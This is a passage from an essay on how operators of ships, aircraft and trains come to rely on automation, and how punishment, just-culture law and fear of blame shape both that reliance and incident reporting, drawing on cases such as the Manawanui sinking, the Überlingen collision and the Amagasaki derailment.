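The crew did not know they were relying on the autopilot, so they were not deciding whether to trust it or override it. The officers no doubt knew that the navy could punish them for losing a ship, but there is no sign that this affected what they did on the bridge. Fear of punishment might have made someone check the autopilot earlier, as a matter of routine. Once the crew had misread the problem, they had every reason to save the ship, but they were trying to fix the wrong fault.

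In March 2026 the navy charged three officers under military law. According to the New Zealand Defence Force (2026), one is charged with negligently causing a ship to be lost and another with negligently permitting the loss. The third is charged with negligently permitting the loss or, alternatively, negligently failing to perform a duty, and also with a separate count of failing to perform a duty. PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other navy officers charged over sinking* (2026) identified the accused as the commanding officer, a lieutenant commander and the officer of the watch. None had entered a plea, but the commanding officer intended to defend the charges.

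Negligently causing a ship to be lost carries up to two years in prison. RNZ's *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking 'unprecedented'* (2026) reports that a retired law professor who has sat on military court panels believes nobody in New Zealand has faced such charges before. If so, the officers would have had no earlier case to help them judge how likely prosecution was.

The defence specialist John Battersby pointed out in PMN's *Manawanui court martial announced as Safata still faces fallout from sinking* that a court martial focuses on individual responsibility. Poor training could therefore explain the accident without excusing the people who had received it.

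The Defence Force announced the charges without setting a trial date. By late October 2026 the sinking had become an election issue. Winston Peters, leader of the New Zealand First party, said that the captain had not been qualified and called it "appalling" that the ship had been examining a reef on autopilot. Samoa News' *Winston Peters defends NZ First ad blaming "wokeness" for navy ship sinking* (2026) mentions no trial or verdict. Nobody has published a measurement of whether the case has changed how other naval officers use autopilots.

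### Two merchant ships

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* in 1995 is the standard maritime example of overreliance on automation. Within about an hour of the cruise ship's leaving Bermuda for Boston, the antenna cable of its satellite receiver came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current. It signaled the change with a brief chirping alarm and a few small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by those estimates for well over a day, until the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the more than 1,500 people on board was hurt.

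The officers had plotted the ship's position regularly, but from the same receiver, although they could have compared it with an independent radio system. On the last evening the second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy marking the route, when he had not. He later told the NTSB, the American accident investigators, that the satellite position showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. His explanation suggests that he reported what the receiver implied he should have seen because he trusted it, rather than out of the fear that led an employee to shade a report at Amagasaki.

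He had an obvious interest in giving a respectable reason, so his explanation doesn't rule out fear of the master. But the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, poor training, the system's design, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Nothing in its findings suggests that a penalty influenced how the officers used the equipment, so severe overreliance can evidently develop without one.

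In the *Solong* case, the sanction came after the accident. On 10 March 2025 the container ship hit an anchored tanker, the *Stena Immaculate*, off the east coast of England at about 16 knots, and one of the *Solong*'s crew died. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found in its interim report that the *Solong*'s master was alone on watch and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. At the master's trial for manslaughter, prosecutors said the bridge watch alarm had been off.

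If they were right, the master did not use the alarm even though the law required it, like the crews who switched it off on other cargo ships. That does not show what he thought about the alarm or the chance of being caught.

According to reports of the trial, he said that he had tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering and had pressed the wrong button. If so, the last moments resembled those on the *Manawanui*, where someone also tried to steer a ship that was still on autopilot. The jury convicted him, but the conviction is evidence of how courts treat a failed watch and doesn't explain why he relied on the autopilot.

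### When the controller and the machine disagree

Some flight crews have had to choose between following a machine and following a person with authority over them. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite, because if the crew told to climb descends instead, both aircraft will be descending.

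Two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided over Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused the two flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS. Violent last-second manoeuvring injured about 100 people on the 747. The captain said he had already begun to descend, could see the other aircraft, and feared that changing to a climb might stall his own.

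On 1 July 2002 the same conflict arose over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, handling the traffic alone, told a Russian Tupolev to descend. Seconds later TCAS told its crew to climb. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points out that TCAS is telling them to climb, and another answers that the controller is sending them down. The crew continued to descend. The other aircraft, a cargo Boeing 757, was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

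Both crews followed a human instruction over an automated one, so automation clearly played a part. There is no evidence about the role of penalties, since punishment comes up in neither the captain's explanation nor the recording. The German investigators emphasised confusion in the rules. International and national procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. A crew trained on that manual might well have felt safer obeying the controller, but that is a guess.

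Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee controller and his supervisor, but not the 747's captain. A court acquitted the controllers in 2006, an appeal court convicted them in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended sentences in 2010. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the captain's decision to disregard TCAS had broken the causal link between the controllers' mistake and the injuries. It found that his decision was not abnormal in the circumstances and that the controller's instruction had influenced it.

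After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide in 2007. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and a fourth employee a fine. The controller on duty never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004.

### A duty to follow the machine

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made its procedures for TCAS instructions explicit. Pilots must respond to them immediately, even if they conflict with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed. The procedures also relieve the controller of responsibility for separating that aircraft from others affected by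 the manoeuvre.

Before a duty of this kind, a pilot who followed TCAS against a controller might have had to justify disobeying an instruction. Under the duty, a pilot who follows the controller against TCAS has to explain why. In the threshold model, the duty brings the penalty for wrongly following, *F*, close to zero and leaves a substantial penalty for wrongly overriding, *O*. The model therefore predicts that pilots will follow TCAS even when they have serious doubts about it.

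For a ship's officer that would be a dangerous distortion, but for TCAS it is the purpose of the rule. A pilot has only seconds to respond and often can't judge from a distant light whether the other aircraft is above or below. An override also endangers people who rely on the two systems coordinating. Punishing overrides does little to encourage checking, but this matters less when there is hardly any time to check.

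When pilots must follow TCAS, blame for a bad instruction moves towards the people who design, certify and maintain the system, since the pilot had no real choice. The two accidents had shown that TCAS could fail to reverse its instructions in time if one crew did the opposite of what was instructed. Engineers corrected this logic in a later version. Pilots keep some responsibility, because they must still recognise when a climb or descent would endanger the aircraft.

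None of these conditions holds for the officer whose collision-avoidance aid recommends a turn towards a faint echo. The fishing boat carries no matching system, and the aid may not have detected it at all. If the officer had a duty to follow the aid, he or she would have a good defence after a collision, but the officer's doubt would no longer protect the fishermen. A company that ordered its crews to follow the aid would give them part of that defence without the evidence that justified the TCAS rule.

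An airline can encourage reliance on automation without strictly requiring it. In 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit a sea wall, and three passengers died. The pilot expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but had unintentionally put it in a mode that did not. The NTSB noted that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage flying by hand on ordinary flights. It found that more practice in manual flight might have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power. The NTSB therefore linked company policy to the crew's reliance through lost practice, not through fear of a penalty for switching the automation off.

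### Hindsight and the journeys nobody investigates

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome, so the warnings look clearer to them than they were at the time. In its summary of the Amagasaki accident, for example, the Japan Transport Safety Board says that JR West should have given the curve priority for ATS, because trains could approach it at 120 km/h and a simple calculation gave an overturning speed of 104 km/h. In its longer guide, however, the board defends the view that the company could not easily have recognised the need as urgent. Investigators had found only five comparable derailments since April 1970, none of them fatal, and three of those involved freight trains on one line in Hokkaido.

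Both statements can be true, since people may not think to do a simple calculation until a train has overturned. Hindsight can also make operators' choices look worse. A survey ship spends much of its time steering long straight lines, which an autopilot does well, but using the autopilot near a reef sounds reckless once the ship has sunk.

A deeper problem is that accident files leave out the cases in which fear prevented a mistake. More than 600,000 trains had passed the Amagasaki curve in the nine or so years since the railway tightened it. Many of their drivers must have worried about retraining, and some may have driven more carefully because of it. Suppose fear distracts ten drivers who would otherwise have braked on time, but prompts thirty others to brake on time who would otherwise have been late. The penalty would have prevented more mistakes than it caused, but those files could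 include only the ten, because nobody investigates trains that slow down on time.

The same gap affects overrides. An officer who rejects bad advice and avoids hitting the fishing boat has no accident to explain, and neither does one who follows good advice out of fear. Accidents can show that a particular chain of events is possible, as Amagasaki does for fear and distraction, but not how often it happens or whether the penalty does more harm than good.

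Investigators also depend on what people are willing to tell them. A surviving operator may be reluctant to admit putting a job or licence ahead of safety, or may find it convenient to blame the employer's discipline. Investigators can't question an operator who has died. According to Railway Gazette, the head of the Amagasaki investigation said of the driver that "the data recorder could not record his mental state".

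Reports of near misses would fill some of these gaps, if people made them. Before the Amagasaki crash, at least one other JR West driver had taken the same curve too fast while thinking up an excuse. According to the board's summary, drivers had not told the company about incidents like those that preceded the crash, probably in part because they could face retraining or discipline.

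## How punishment affects reporting, and what just culture changes

The JR West drivers who kept quiet about speeding into curves left their colleagues and employer unaware of how often it happened. Similarly, an officer who keeps quiet about an aid's bad advice leaves its other users unaware of how often it gives such advice. This is the slowest way that sanctions affect trust, and it affects even people whom nobody has threatened.

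### How missing reports distort trust

Suppose a fleet uses a collision-avoidance aid 1,000 times and it gives wrong advice 40 times, so it is 96% reliable. In most of those 40 cases, the officer followed the advice for a while or noticed the problem late, and would have to include that in a report. If officers report one fault in ten, the company, the other crews and the maker see only four faults, and the aid appears to be 99.6% reliable.

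This can cancel out the extra care that penalties produce. In the threshold model, equal penalties of 3 made a check worthwhile once the officer put the chance of wrong advice above 2.5%. Under the same penalties, an officer who knew the real figure of 4% would check, but one who believed the record's 0.4% would not.

Officers can correct the record only roughly from their own experience. If faults occur at random and officers notice them all, an officer who uses the aid 25 times has a 36% chance of seeing no fault and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which would suggest a reliability of 92% at best. About a third of the aid's users could therefore trust it too much, and about a quarter could trust it too little.

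Rumour can make the suspicion worse. Officers who know that colleagues hide faults may stop believing the record. If they guess that crews report only one fault in fifty, they will take the four faults on file to mean 200 actual faults and conclude that the aid is wrong one time in five. They are also more likely to hear about a near collision than about any of the 960 uneventful uses.

The missing reports probably aren't a random sample either. Crews can report a blank screen without embarrassing anyone, but an officer who followed wrong advice has more to lose. Reports would therefore cover breakdowns fairly well but poorly cover the faults that lead to commission errors. Nobody seems to have studied this whole process for a shipboard aid, but there is good evidence about what seafarers choose not to report.

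### What tanker crews kept quiet about

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, in force since 1998, requires shipping companies to have a system for reporting accidents and hazardous incidents. Syamantak Bhattacharya, a researcher at Cardiff University, studied how it worked in two tanker companies with good safety reputations (*The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, 2012). He interviewed 20 office staff, spent 49 days on four ships, and interviewed 67 seafarers for about 90 minutes each. He also read company files and kept a diary of what he saw on board.

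Both companies had written no-blame policies, but fear of blame was the most common finding on all four ships. Bhattacharya's (2009) doctoral thesis, *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health*, describes an oil spill he witnessed during loading. About 200 litres escaped, 20 of them into the water. The officer on duty cleaned up without raising the alarm and later said reporting the spill could ruin his career. On another ship, an engineer's mistake cut the power, and the ship nearly hit another vessel. The captain did not tell the office because he expected managers to identify the engineer and damage his career.

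Crews had reasons for these fears. Bhattacharya found that managers had identified an error by seafarers in 42 of 50 randomly selected incident reports. One company's form had more than 60 questions, including "Were short-cuts taken?" Some captains also feared that a report could reach port inspectors and lead to their arrest.

That company also had a one-page near-miss form that anyone could fill in anonymously. Among the seafarers interviewed, only captains and safety officers had used it. The ship kept numbered copies on board, one man thought colleagues would recognise his handwriting, and a junior officer called the form "a trap". Managers kept asking for more near misses, so one captain sent about two a month, chosen so that they would harm nobody. According to *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019), by a different researcher with the same surname, many companies now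 set quotas for such reports. Quotas can increase the number of reports without adding much information.

Managers had noticed that crews reported selectively. One said that crews readily reported injuries, illness and machinery breakdowns but left out operational errors. That pattern would hide bad advice from an automated aid.

Two companies can't represent a whole industry, and the fieldwork is almost twenty years old. Ratings (seafarers who are not officers) also regarded many near misses as part of the job, so fear wasn't the only obstacle to reporting. But the failure of the short anonymous form suggests that paperwork was not the main problem.

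Interviews cannot show what share of incidents goes unreported. Researchers in two London maternity units, whose work the thesis cites, estimated it by reading the notes of 500 deliveries. They found 196 incidents that staff should have reported, but staff had reported fewer than a quarter of them. Staff had reported nearly half of the serious incidents and only 15% of the minor ones. At that rate, the aid in the example would still appear to be more than 99% reliable.

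### Recorders and discipline

If a ship logs every recommendation from its automated aid and every response, the company has evidence of near misses even when nobody reports them, and can use it to look for faults. But the log may show only that the officer turned the opposite way to the recommendation. If the officer did so after seeing the light of a boat the aid never detected, the company will learn that only if the officer explains.

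Officers may explain less if their employer can use the same data to dismiss them. IMO guidelines treat the shipowner as the owner of the voyage data recorder and its contents, so a company can generally review a bridge recording and act on it, within the limits of employment and privacy law. European aviation law is stricter and largely reserves cockpit voice recordings for safety investigations, although a competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. Airlines may use flight data more widely if they remove names or follow secure procedures.

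There appear to be no published figures on how often shipping companies discipline officers on the basis of recorder data, or on how this affects the officers' use of automation. The closest evidence concerns paper records. Senior officers on all four ships Bhattacharya studied feared that inspectors would treat an incomplete checklist as proof of negligence, and some invented entries to protect themselves. The ITF Seafarers' Trust's *Culture of Adjustment* also lists fear of sanctions from shore managers among the reasons for falsifying records of working hours, though 17 of the 20 seafarers interviewed blamed insufficient crew.

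A recorder is harder to falsify than a checklist, but officers can change what it captures. They might say less on the bridge, or acknowledge alarms promptly without looking at them.

### Where aviation draws the line

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts just culture into EU law for civil aviation. It protects people whose conduct was "commensurate with their experience and training". They lose that protection for wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

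The employer applies this test first. Each organisation must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Each member state must designate a body to which employees can complain if they think their employer has broken the rules. Prosecutors and courts still decide whether the conduct was a crime.

Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report significant events within 72 hours. The organisation must appoint people to handle reports independently and protect the identity of everyone involved, and national databases must not contain names. Employers may not penalise people because of the contents of a report, and the report can't be used against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. People who are required to report an event and deliberately don't lose this protection.

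Protection from prosecution is weaker. States should not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn about *only* from a report, and national criminal law takes precedence even over this rule. If police learn of the same event from a recording or an injured passenger, the protection may not apply. Member states may extend the ban on using reports to cover civil and criminal cases, but they do not have to, and victims can still sue.

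People who design and manufacture aircraft also have a duty to report, and makers can request data about their own equipment from the central European database. This addresses the problem in the worked example, because the maker could learn about the faults that individual crews had seen.

The legal test is hard to apply in some cases. Suppose a similar rule applied at sea, and a ship's officer had for months acknowledged every alarm without looking, as everyone else on board did, until one alarm was real. The risk the officer ignored looks obvious afterwards, but nobody on board had treated it as a risk. Some hospitals use a middle category for habits like this. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* describes a version of just culture in which managers respond to human error by redesigning the system, to risky habits by coaching, and to recklessness by considering discipline. The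 response depends on the behaviour and not just on the outcome, so two officers with the same habit should receive the same treatment even if only one hits a boat.

### Weaker protection at sea

Shipping has no equivalent international rule that stops an employer from acting against an officer for making a report. IMO guidance encourages companies to adopt a just culture, but it is not binding. The guidelines on fair treatment after an accident deal mainly with detention and legal rights, so they offer little to an officer who reports a near miss and then isn't offered another contract. Many of the seafarers in Bhattacharya's study feared they would not be rehired if they reported a near miss.

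Removing names from reports would also protect a ship's officer less than a pilot at a large airline. In its evaluation of the aviation rules, the European Commission (2021) found that people in small organisations could still work out who was involved from the circumstances. Similarly, a report that a ship turned at three in the morning identifies the officer of the watch even if it names no one.

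A lack of near-miss reports is therefore little evidence that a ship is safe. Baird Maritime's *Near-missing the mark* describes a fatal accident in the lift shaft of a container ship. British investigators found that the ship had sent no near-miss reports in the previous six months.

### Japanese railways after 2005

JR East, which runs trains in eastern Japan, has looked beyond the driver for the causes of accidents for longer than JR West has. In December 1988 an accident at Higashi-Nakano in Tokyo killed a driver and a passenger. The union and the company then adopted the principle of moving "from pursuing responsibility to investigating the cause", according to *Safety Culture @ JREU*, a presentation by the union (Kato, 2024).

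The same union later accused JR East of abandoning that principle. Izumi (2010), in *Placing Blame on the Driver Alone Will Not Lead to a Culture of Safety*, describes an incident at Hirosaki in May 2009. A driver left his cab to unlock a door for the conductor, and the train rolled 30 centimetres. He stopped it but didn't report the movement. He had 15 minutes to turn the train round, and set off worrying about whether he should have reported it. He had not noted the 25 km/h speed limit at the points ahead, and crossed them at 56 km/h. He used the ordinary brake instead of the emergency brake, partly because he feared retraining, and stopped a kilometre later.

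JR East supervised and tested the driver for several weeks, partly on a simulator, and then told him he was no longer qualified to drive. The union objected that the simulator was for training, that the company had published no standard for disqualification, and that the points had no automatic train stop. Engineers installed one afterwards. Izumi accepted that the driver bore some responsibility, but thought the company should have investigated why the train had rolled and why he had been afraid to say so.

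One reason may have been a whiteboard near where crews reported for duty. Managers wrote the latest mistake on it, and drivers hoped somebody else would make one so that their own would disappear. Union members said colleagues had become afraid to tell the truth.

This account comes from one side of a dispute, and the driver's thoughts are partly the union's reconstruction. JR East replied that speeding over the points was serious and that the 30-centimetre movement had not caused it. Drivers also did not all think badly of the company. In a survey reported in *The importance of workplace education for ensuring railway safety* (Suzuki, 2017), 86% of JR East drivers saw a difference between their own instructors and those at other JR companies, whom they described as blaming drivers and failing to stand up for them. By 2014 JR East was publicly committing itself to prompt reporting and open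 discussion of causes (JR East, 2014), though a company can make that commitment and still use a whiteboard.

After Amagasaki, the government changed the law to place more responsibility on railway companies. According to Adachi, the changes included requiring an executive-level safety officer, allowing the government to order that officer's dismissal, and raising corporate fines. The government also required automatic train stops at certain curves, which protect passengers even when the driver is distracted by worry.

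JR West took until 2016 to stop disciplining staff for accidents caused by human error, and it kept penalties for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. Small pay deductions could still cause resentment. In 2020 the company withheld less than 100 yen in pay from a driver who had gone to the wrong platform and caused a short delay. It argued that he had not been working during that time and that the deduction was not a punishment, but a court ordered it to pay him.

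### Whether protection works

People have filed fewer reports after learning that others could use them. In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of reports under a freedom of information law. By 1998 it was receiving half as many as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), a presentation by the authority. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers after an airliner at Schiphol had to abandon its take-off because a jumbo jet was being towed across the runway. The court found fault but imposed no punishment, yet the number of reports from controllers still fell by 50%, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal.

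Reporting has increased where reporters gained stronger protection. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory and gave reporters immunity. The law also made breaching their confidentiality an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. An ICAO conference paper describes a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years. In the United States, controllers filed far more voluntary reports under a new safety programme than before, according to Rosenkrans (2012). Bhattacharya's thesis cites an American hospital where reports rose more than fivefold within six months after an anonymous form was introduced.

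These comparisons have no control groups, and most of the programmes changed several things at once. The EU figures have the same problem. Annual reports in the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than the Commission had forecast from traffic and earlier trends. But the regulation also widened the duty to report and standardised the forms. Its just-culture provisions were the least fully implemented, since 11 states had not designated the required body and only seven had any arrangement with their judicial authorities. Some of the increase may therefore have had little to do with reduced fear. The falls in Denmark and the Netherlands are better evidence that fear reduces reporting, because they followed a specific exposure.

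The evidence on safety is weaker. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) reports that accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, whereas the Commission had forecast a flat rate without it. The Commission concludes that reporting probably contributed, but says it can't separate the effect of reporting from that of everything else airlines and regulators were doing. In health care, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 review, found no study that had tracked actual reporting rates over time as a main outcome.

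None of these sources measured whether operators relied on automation differently after a reporting policy changed. In the worked example, fuller reporting would bring trust closer to the aid's real reliability, but perhaps not immediately. If the fleet started reporting 20 of its 40 faults instead of four, officers might think the aid had become five times worse and begin to reject good advice. The company would need to tell them that only the reporting had changed.

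### Deterrence, victims and employers

Managers in Bhattacharya's study defended taking action against individuals. They said they were responsible for the ships, and that someone who had made a dangerous mistake might repeat it. One said he couldn't promote a chief officer to captain after "more than his share of accidents". Their concern is reasonable, because a record of accidents can be evidence about competence, and an employer who ignored it would put the crew at risk.

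The drivers at Amagasaki and Hirosaki feared retraining, which supporters of just culture usually recommend instead of punishment, because it could end their driving careers. A company can't use reports to decide who is fit to work and also promise that reporting will never hurt anyone's career. It could instead assess everyone regularly by other means, though this costs more and would catch problems later.

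The broader argument for deterrence is that punishing one person makes others careful. Laboratory experiments give this some support, because students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. No study seems to compare accident rates among similar crews under harsh and lenient discipline. There is better evidence that punishment reduces reporting, but the lost reports matter only if someone would have acted on them.

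Suppose officers in the worked example's fleet follow 10 of the 40 pieces of wrong advice, and a threat of punishment would cut this to six. Without the threat, full reporting lets the maker fix half the faults, and officers follow five of the remaining 20. Leniency is then slightly safer. If nobody reads the reports, officers still follow 10, and the threat is clearly safer. This possibility is a real weakness in the case for protection, because 23 of 25 industry representatives at a European workshop said it was unclear what happened to reports once the authorities had them.

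Victims have a claim to accountability that better reporting does not satisfy. The drowned fishermen's families may want someone to answer for the deaths even if a conviction would prevent no future accident. The EU rules still allow them to sue and allow serious misconduct to be prosecuted, but the families may never see a confidential report that may contain the frankest account of what happened. Victims give up more under full immunity of the Danish kind, and the system mainly benefits future passengers.

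Confidentiality can also protect the employer. The EU regulation bars authorities and organisations from using reports to attribute blame or liability to anyone, so it protects an airline that ignored repeated warnings as well as the pilot who sent them. Courts can still use other evidence, such as maintenance records. A law could instead protect individual reporters but let courts use their reports, with names removed, to show what the company knew. Companies might then discourage reporting, so the law would also need to penalise them for suppressing it.

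Moving liability to companies meets part of the demand for accountability, and the ISM Code was an attempt to do this. A study of 268 Greek shipping accidents, cited by Bhattacharya, found that the share due to human error fell from about 64% to 52% after the Code. These are shares of accidents, not accident rates, and the researchers did not account for market conditions or the oil companies' own inspections. In Bhattacharya's two companies, managers who had become legally responsible for safety responded by checking paperwork and looking for the seafarer at fault.

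Liability rules must not make a company better off for blaming its crew. *Shipping's 'blame culture' is a barrier to preventing accidents and deaths*, from IMarEST, the marine engineers' professional body, links blame culture to shipping's dependence on liability insurance. If an owner pays the same amount whether the officer misread the radar or the automated aid failed to detect the boat, it has less reason to blame the officer.

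Similarly, a maker of decision aids that must pay for known faults has a reason to fix them, but also a reason to avoid hearing about them. Aviation addresses this by requiring manufacturers' staff to report faults too. No comparable duty covers a collision-avoidance aid that only advises a ship's officer, and there are no data on whether such a duty would change how much officers trust the aid.
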